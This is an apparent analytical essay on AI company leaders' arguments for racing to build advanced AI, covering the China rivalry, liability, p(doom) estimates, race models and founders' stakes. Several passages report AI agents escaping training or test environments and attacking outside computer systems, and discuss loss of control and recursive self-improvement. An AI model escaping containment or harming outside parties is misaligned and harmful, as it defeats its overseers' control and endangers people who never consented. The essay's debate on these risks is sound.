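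Amodei concedes the main difficulty. He writes that a company does more to raise others' standards when it is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic's record still supports the strategy. That record cannot show how fast or how carefully OpenAI and Google would have worked if Anthropic had never existed, which is the number needed for the table.

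A leader who also defends his work by citing AI's benefits, such as cures for disease, faces a further problem. If others would build AI nearly as fast, they would also find the cures nearly as fast. He can say that his company makes the arrival of AI safer or that it brings the cures forward, but the more credit he takes for speed, the harder it is to deny that he has sped up the danger.

### Staying ahead of authoritarian states

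In his January essay, Amodei argued that if every company in the democratic world agreed to slow down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI is worth so much to an army and an economy and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. By June he was comparing a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears what AI could do for a police state. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his remark that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and his view that China is most likely to overtake the United States.

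Zuckerberg agrees about the stakes. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he writes that competitors copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. He thinks a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put that lead at risk.

Amodei puts more weight on chips. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a lab with more chips can train a better model, however efficient the methods become. In 2025 he judged that China's chips were about four years behind Nvidia's. Export controls on chips and the machines that make them could hold authoritarian states back for a few years. In his January essay he describes those years as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. On this view, the purpose of a lead is to let democracies slow down a little, so rivalry with China doesn't justify going as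 fast as possible.

The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, called the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS" and one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries' AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's plan for an alliance of democracies as Cold War logic. That logic can be self-fulfilling, because if officials in Washington and Beijing each assume that the other side will never slow down, neither will, and each will take the other's speed as proof. Winning would also be worth little if the winner could not control the AI it had built.

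Amodei accepts that there is a "genuine tension" between building carefully and staying ahead. Even in 2025, he thought the United States and China might agree on limited measures against loss of control of AI if strong evidence of the danger appeared, as rival powers have over nuclear weapons. In November 2026 he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. He can therefore partly agree with Graylin. Zuckerberg has less room to do so, because he thinks a month could matter.

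All of this concerns which countries should lead, and has little bearing on whether anyone should trust the companies. Amodei openly names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control huge data centres, know best how to use their models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He also warns that democracies could turn the same tools on their own citizens. Someone could accept his whole argument about China and still conclude that elected governments should control the labs very tightly.

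### Customers, courts and safety

Zuckerberg thinks the labs already have good reason to be careful. In a post on 15 September 2026, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, he wrote that labs have "a strong natural incentive" to get alignment right because customers will reject agents that ignore their instructions. He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm. He cited as evidence Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company had held back for several months to make it safe and secure (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)).

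Huang said at a conference the same day that companies should pause if they notice that their product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Huamani also quotes him as saying that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws or regulations are needed.

AI companies will probably fix many everyday faults without a regulator asking them to. If an AI agent deletes its users' files or books the wrong flights, the users will notice and leave unless the company fixes it.

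However, the worst harms would fall on people who are not customers. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in the summer, the victims had not bought anything from OpenAI. The models had escaped from a training environment, so no dissatisfied user could have cancelled a subscription. An agent can also be perfectly aligned with its user and still do harm, because some customers, such as terrorists, want things that nobody should give them.

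Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, a twentieth of the expected damage. Liability therefore deters a company much less from risking a disaster far larger than its worth than from risking harm it could pay for, and no court could award damages if a disaster left nobody to sue.

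Zuckerberg's August essay contains a better reply than his September post. He argues that if enough people have powerful AI, they can check one another's power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would win cases he ought to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, everyone could use AI to find and repair the weaknesses that an attacker's AI would exploit. Zuckerberg also proposes giving the government early versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems.

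This argument is more convincing for software than for biology. People can repair a program within hours but cannot do the same for everyone's immune system, and an attacker would need to succeed only once. Zuckerberg says that there are few precedents for judging how likely such attacks are, and that society should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples", but the first example could be a pandemic.

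His essay also describes two dangers that customers could do little about. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, in which case customers would have no product to stop buying. He also writes that any lab that does not put substantial computing power into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that works on better AI, will "inherently fall behind". Here competition pushes labs towards the danger. He proposes that labs commit most of their computing power to serving people, but this depends on their choosing to do so.

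Amodei accepts that competition can reward safety, but he does not think it is enough. His race to the top, which he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand, relies on it. Yet in June he compared advanced AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and asked for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous releases. Carmakers and airlines also risk losing customers and being sued, and few people think that makes safety rules for them unnecessary. Musk would use competition differently. He told the Economist that rivals should have a week or two to examine each new model, because they have the expertise to find its faults and an incentive to point them out.

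### Where the leaders contradict one another

Zuckerberg says every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" and go at whatever pace safety requires. According to Semafor, Amodei and Hassabis had suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The three men may be thinking of different kinds of slowdown. Meta could delay one product for several months and stay in business, but a lab that stopped training better models while its rivals carried on might soon have nothing that people wanted to buy. The Muse delay also fits badly with Zuckerberg's warning about a single month. He can reply that Meta chose its delay, whereas a law would hold back every American lab at once, but then the danger depends on who orders the delay as well as how long it lasts.

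The leaders also disagree about who should have the most powerful systems. Zuckerberg wants to distribute them as widely as possible, partly through open models that anyone can download. He sees it as a threat in itself if a few careful companies hold back their best work. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes, which would make them too dangerous to distribute widely. Altman and Pachocki want power to be widely shared, as Zuckerberg does, but they also agree with Amodei that the world should be able to slow down.

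In his sharpest remark about his rivals, Zuckerberg writes that he cannot see why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs and leave humanity largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future". Amodei replies in his November essay that the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, which is why he wants careful people among the builders. This explains why he builds AI, but it is less of an answer to why anyone would rush to do so.

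Amodei has also contradicted himself. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace". The two positions are closer than they sound, because in January he already hoped for a slight moderation, which export controls would make possible, and in November he still opposed a full pause. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's runaway agents had shown what could go wrong. But those reasons only make slowing down more desirable. In January he had objected that it could not work, because authoritarian states would carry on even if all the democracies agreed to slow down, and AI was no less valuable to China by September.

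## The charge of recklessness

The leaders defend themselves by arguing that careful people make AI safer by building it themselves. Jacob Coxon, who worked among people who believed this, spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 because, he wrote, both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

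Two people still working at Anthropic backed him up, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

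The simplest form of the charge is that the leaders are building a product they say might kill everyone. OpenAI gave critics an example. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and that he favoured a slower pace. Two days later, the company told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

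### Who makes the charge

The most uncompromising critics are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives an AI drives that nobody chose, that an AI much cleverer than people would act on those drives using resources people need to live, and that its developers would get no second attempt. On this view a careful lab is hardly better than a careless one, because neither knows how to make such an AI safe. They want governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from developing it.

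Other critics think a good outcome is possible but that the companies are moving too fast to achieve it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for methods behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that researchers were "only just beginning to get a handle" on analysing even the simplest decision-making systems, let alone machines able to design their own successors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that researchers may not be much further along today.

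All three signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, launched in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

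*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal that AI workers published in July, is milder. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Amodei signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, so the appeal was hardly an accusation against them. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the researcher Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included many senior scientists.

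Resignations are harder to interpret. Someone who gives up a very well-paid job over safety is probably sincere but may still be wrong, and people leave for mixed reasons. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the "world is in peril", but Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he meant several crises, not only AI. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about its core priorities. He now leads safety research at Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar, so he evidently objected more to how OpenAI was building AI than to building it at all.

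### What makes a risk reckless

Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal laws, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and when doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but did not is negligent instead. Nobody is prosecuting the leaders of AI companies under the Code, but its definition breaks a vague charge into questions that evidence can help to answer: whether the leaders knew of the risk, whether it was substantial, and whether they had a good enough reason to take it.

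Even a very large risk can be justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* includes an example from the Code's drafters, in which a surgeon performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient. He is not reckless if he reasonably thinks that the patient has "no other, safer chance". Amodei's defence is much the same. He argues that someone will build powerful AI whether or not his company does, so it is better for a careful developer to build it.

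But the surgeon's patient is already dying and has normally agreed to the operation. Many sick people are dying, but humanity as a whole is not, and nobody has asked people whether they agree. The Statement on Superintelligence demands public support, which would be something like the patient's consent.

An AI company can spend money on safety and still be reckless, just as a driver with excellent brakes can be reckless if he races through a town. The safety measures count in the company's favour, but it has to justify the risk that remains.

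Several of the leaders knew there was a risk. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the full text. Musk did not sign the statement, but two months earlier he had signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He founded xAI the same year.

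Zuckerberg, Huang and Nadella did not sign the extinction statement. Zuckerberg and Huang say that customers, courts and markets will keep companies careful enough. If they believe that and are wrong, they are "negligent" under the Code, while the leaders who speak openly about the danger face the graver charge of recklessness. That is a little unfair to the leaders who speak openly, since refusing to look at a danger can be worse than honestly deciding to accept it. Zuckerberg would also find it hard to claim that nobody told him of the danger, because Meta AI's own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July appeal and warned in his comment of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

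### The odds that leaders and critics give

People in the industry call an estimate of the chance of catastrophe a "p(doom)". The table draws on *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Nolan's report (for Hubinger's estimate), and *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Geoffrey Irving is a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

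| Person | Chance | Of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 2023 |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom | 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing everyone within ten years | September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic outcome | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Doom | August 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dying | October 2026 |
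| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Doom | On a 2025 list |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Doom | On a 2025 list |

Scribner gives no number for the other leaders. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in September 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Hassabis declined to give a figure in a 2025 interview but said the risk was not zero.

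The estimates do not all describe the same event. Amodei's includes disasters that people would survive, while Hubinger's covers only extinction within a set period. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly an average American's yearly chance of dying from all other causes combined. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

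Amodei and Musk give about the same odds of an AI catastrophe as Hinton and Bengio. The four disagree about whether anything justifies taking that risk. Only people like LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, disagree with them mainly about how large the risk is.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In the same essay he said he was not claiming certainty "or even likelihood", and that much stronger government action would need more evidence of imminent danger. A chance of 10% or more had been enough for him to want limited rules, but not drastic action.

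### What AI researchers think

Surveys can show whether these people are typical of their field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But someone could favour that policy while putting the chance of extinction at 2%, or while worrying mainly about jobs.

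The probabilities people usually cite come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The typical researcher was less worried than Amodei but still put the chance at one in twenty.

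The answers depend partly on how the question is worded. In the group's 2022 survey, the median was also 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified that it would happen because people lost control of AI. Both figures cannot be right, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from the harm AI does now through discrimination and the loss of privacy.

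Answers also depend on who is asked. People attending a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the researchers' figure. University College London surveyed a broader group of 4,260 researchers in summer 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9% thought the opposite. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain in their paper on the survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate with extreme promises and threats.

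A researcher can agree with that majority and still fear a catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, a risk most people would not accept when boarding a plane.

### How sincere people can take too much risk

The leaders could mean everything they say about safety and still take more risk than any of them would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows one way this could happen, using a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

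In the model, each team has a certain amount of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team builds the AI, and the chance that the AI is safe equals that team's care. If the winner's care is 0.3, there is a 70% chance of a disaster for everyone. Teams also differ in enmity, which measures how much they would mind a rival winning safely. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

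Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the team behind considers losing as bad as disaster, so it abandons all care to catch up. To stay in front, the leader must limit its own care to 0.2, which makes disaster 80% likely. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can raise its care to 0.5, because its rival would rather lose than take the even greater risk needed to overtake it. At an enmity of 0.2 or below, the leader takes full care and there is no disaster. In each case, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

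Extra teams tend to make the race more dangerous, because the second-best team is usually closer to the leader when there are more teams. If skill varies at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities.

Real companies run many races instead of one, taking care sometimes improves a product, and governments can step in, so nobody should treat the 80% as a forecast. The model is more useful for showing how much depends on enmity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). That amounts to an enmity of about 1, as does Sutskever's fear in 2017 that Hassabis or Musk could become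 a dictator, because he feared what they might do with an AI that worked.

Also in 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a different trap, which they named the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even without rivalry, when any one person can start a project that affects everyone.

Suppose the project's true value is −1, so that the world is better off without it. Ten people judge it honestly, but each estimate contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. Each person has about a 16% chance of making that mistake and about an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%. There is therefore about an 82% chance that at least one person goes ahead, which is enough for the project to happen.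 If the ten had averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of going ahead would have been less than 0.1%.

The person who goes ahead with a project is likely to be the one who has overestimated it most, and that person will be sincere. People who doubt the project do not go ahead, so they are not among the leaders the public sees. Yudkowsky, for example, founded his institute in 2000 to build an advanced AI but later changed his mind, which is one reason he does not run an AI lab.

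The curse applies less strongly to the labs because their founders knew one another and read many of the same books, so their errors were not independent. If all ten people made the same error, the chance of going ahead would fall back to 16%. The curse is also harmful only if the project is bad, which is the point in dispute, and it matters less for the decision to open one more lab when several already exist. But it could apply again at each new step, such as handing AI research over to AI systems, if one company's choice would commit everyone else. It also explains how the prediction that "somebody will build it anyway" can be accurate even when building it is a terrible idea.

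### "Just making a wild guess"

One reply to the charge is that nobody knows the odds. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasters have no past AI extinctions to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their numbers only express intuitions. They pointed to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with excellent forecasting records put it at 0.38%.

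They are right that the figures are too weak to support fine calculations. But recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk, not a figure for it, and being unsure of a risk does not make it small. Someone who is 90% confident in LeCun's 0.01% and gives the other 10% to Amodei's lowest figure, 10%, would have an overall estimate of about 1%, or 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. That estimate is also a guess, and people could use the same arithmetic against almost any new technology if they counted every alarming opinion. Amodei and Musk would find it harder to object, because they hold the alarming opinion themselves.

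The acceptable level of risk depends on what people get in return. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of national security practitioners, whose profession cares a great deal about America's lead in AI. For 61% of them, the probability of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the level they would accept to keep that lead. The survey had only 111 respondents.

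Soares uses the experts' disagreement as an argument. Some of them put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2–20% and others above 90%, and he writes that if they disagreed like this about a bridge, "it'd be closed immediately". It would, but a city can close a bridge without a competitor opening the same one, whereas an AI company that stops work may have competitors who continue.

### Stopping alone

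The leaders say it would do little good for one company to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts say a neutral body would have to check that every lab had slowed down. Even Yudkowsky's premises support the leaders on this point. If every lab were 95% likely to kill everyone, stopping one would change almost nothing, which is why he and Soares want a worldwide halt.

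The reply is sound, but it justifies less than it seems to. The surgeon has to believe that there is no safer option, and stopping alone is only one of the options open to an AI leader. He can also campaign for binding rules, publish what he knows about the dangers of his own models, pay for research into verifying a slowdown, or offer to postpone the step that frightens him most if his rivals will do the same. If he is trapped in a race, he has good reason to help end it. A joint slowdown might not cost him much. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so all the labs would gain from a pause that let their revenue catch up with their spending.

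State legislators have asked for something similar. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to slow the most advanced work were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei and Altman can point to their support for the July appeal as a start. Huang cannot give this reply, because he does not want the industry to slow down.

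### Doubts that the danger is real

Besides criticising the numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild themselves around a new tool. They distinguish an AI's abilities from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They argue that companies can limit that power with audits, monitoring and restricted access even if they never solve alignment. On this view, talk of extinction is speculation, and drastic measures against it could do harm by concentrating AI in a few hands.

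Some evidence supports them. Scribner notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. The gap between what models can do and what businesses use them for is also as wide as they would expect. But their safeguards depend on companies keeping AI systems within set limits, and in the summer of 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Recursive self-improvement would also begin inside the labs, where slow adoption by customers would not delay it. By September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

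If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the leaders will not have endangered humanity in this way, but that would only partly clear those who gave high odds. A man who points a revolver at a crowd and pulls the trigger, believing that one chamber in six is loaded, has put nobody at risk if the gun was empty, but few people would trust him with a gun again. The leaders could escape that comparison by saying that they never really believed their own figures, but then they would have to explain why they gave them.

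## The charge of seeking money and power

Some critics say that leaders of AI companies quote high odds of catastrophe because it helps them gain money and power. In their view, promising to cure cancer and warning of extinction serve the same purpose, because the speaker uses both to persuade investors and politicians that his or her company controls something immensely important. The charge comes in several versions, and the people who make it disagree about what AI can do.

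### An oversold product, an empire, an advertisement

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think AI products are much worse than their makers pretend. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for an assortment of unrelated programs, and that chatbots string likely words together without understanding them. In their view, overselling chatbots keeps investors paying and gives employers an excuse to cut jobs. They regard talk of human extinction as more hype, because it makes AI sound powerful and draws attention away from people whom automated systems already harm.

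In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao compares the big AI companies to colonial empires. They take other people's writing and art as training data, rely on badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya, and employ so many of the field's researchers that they shape what the public learns about AI. They also claim a civilising mission, in which a good empire must grow strong enough to beat an evil one. OpenAI's founders saw Google as the evil empire, and Amodei sees authoritarian states that way. Hao's argument does not depend on anyone lying, since many empire-builders have believed in their missions.

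Other critics argue that warnings about AI's dangers serve as advertising. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. The business news site Quartz made a similar complaint about Amodei's January essay. It allowed that he might be sincere but said he was presenting Anthropic "as the only shop that's worrying out loud". It also noted that Anthropic updated Claude on the same day, but this is weak evidence because AI companies release updates all the time. The essay's message is better evidence, because Amodei wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might be one or two years away, and an investor who believes him will want to own part of it.

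Some critics accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed the comparison in a 2023 essay, casting AI executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

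The economics behind this are sound. Suppose a law required safety tests that cost $20 million a year. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the tests would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue, but they would cost a start-up with annual revenue of $40 million half of it.

### Weak or dangerous

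People often accuse the leaders of both hype and recklessness, but evidence that the systems are weak supports the first charge and undermines the second. If chatbots can only string words together, building bigger ones will not wipe out humanity, so an executive who builds them may be a swindler but is not risking everyone's life. If Yudkowsky is right that superhuman AI would kill everyone, the leaders who talk about its power are not exaggerating.

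A critic can claim both that AI is oversold and that it is dangerous if he says which systems he means. A company might oversell this year's model while working on a dangerous one. A weak system can also do serious harm if a hospital or a court relies on it too much, although that harm would fall far short of extinction.

By late 2026 it had become hard to defend the strongest version of Bender and Hanna's argument. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning, including Anthropic's on what she calls a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics, had convinced industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent. The insiders have an interest in believing this, but whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who sells the system that found it. A narrower charge remains, that the leaders inflate their forecasts and the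 value of their companies. Their forecasts need checking against what happened, but there is already some evidence about the companies' value.

### What the leaders own

| Leader | Financial stake | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | About 1.4% of Anthropic | Shares 50.1% of stockholder votes with six co-founders |
| Sam Altman | No direct stake in OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board |
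| Elon Musk | Largest shareholder in SpaceX | Holds most of the votes |
| Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% of Meta | Holds most of the votes |
| Jensen Huang | Between 3% and 4% of Nvidia | No special voting rights |
| Satya Nadella | Well under 0.1% of Microsoft | No special voting rights |
| Demis Hassabis | Sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and now works for Alphabet | No special voting rights |

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It initially raised $81.3 billion, which rose to about $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale bought extra shares. According to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), each of the seven co-founders held stock worth about $20 billion at the next day's price. Each had also sold about $280 million worth, or about 1.4% of their stake.

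All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes. The pledge is not legally binding, and a founder who kept it would still have about $4 billion. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), citing the company's filing, reports that Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, whose money can go only to charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. They are less than 2% of his original holding, so he has yet to give away most of what he pledged.

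Fore (2026) reports in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* that Anthropic's staff gained about $430 billion between them. That could make them less willing to tell a chief executive to stop, since a halt might cost them a fortune. But it could also make them bolder, because people with $100 million can afford to resign.

Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reports that Altman told Vanity Fair he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI, through an old investment, and that not taking shares had been a mistake. He called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing", even though turning down billions of dollars ought to be evidence of good intentions. People may wonder what motivates him if money does not. Asked whether power was his motive, Altman said that this "would be closer to true". He added that he wanted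 to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

Altman is still rich, with a fortune that Forbes estimates at $3.3 billion, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The money comes from investments outside OpenAI, but some of those investments are connected to his job. He was a large shareholder in the discussion site Reddit when it agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data.

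OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does own shares, just under 3% of the company, and Forbes puts his fortune at $25.5 billion. In August 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself in his diary what would get him to $1 billion. Musk used the diary in his lawsuit against the company, and Brockman testified that he had wanted his efforts for OpenAI to be worth something. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether wanting a fortune had led Brockman to betray the nonprofit.

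Someone can have power over a company without owning much of it. Anthropic's founders together hold roughly a tenth of its stock, but *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a single special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a check on them, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay. The special share protects the founders from investors who might want less spent on safety, as well as from anyone else who might oppose their decisions.

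### Companies that have to grow

A company's financial commitments may affect its leader more than his own shares do. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing fast or can get out of some of the contracts. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. Amodei would therefore be asking his investors for a real sacrifice if he slowed that work.

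OpenAI needs outside funding sooner. It was on track to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and was struggling to raise even that. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion. Radar Digital, a small news site, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030 in *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

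There is some evidence that OpenAI oversold itself. In September it told investors that its annualised revenue, a projection of a year's sales from recent ones, would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Even so, a business with $50 billion in sales is selling something its customers want. Bender and Hanna's critique applies more to the price investors were paying for OpenAI than to its product.

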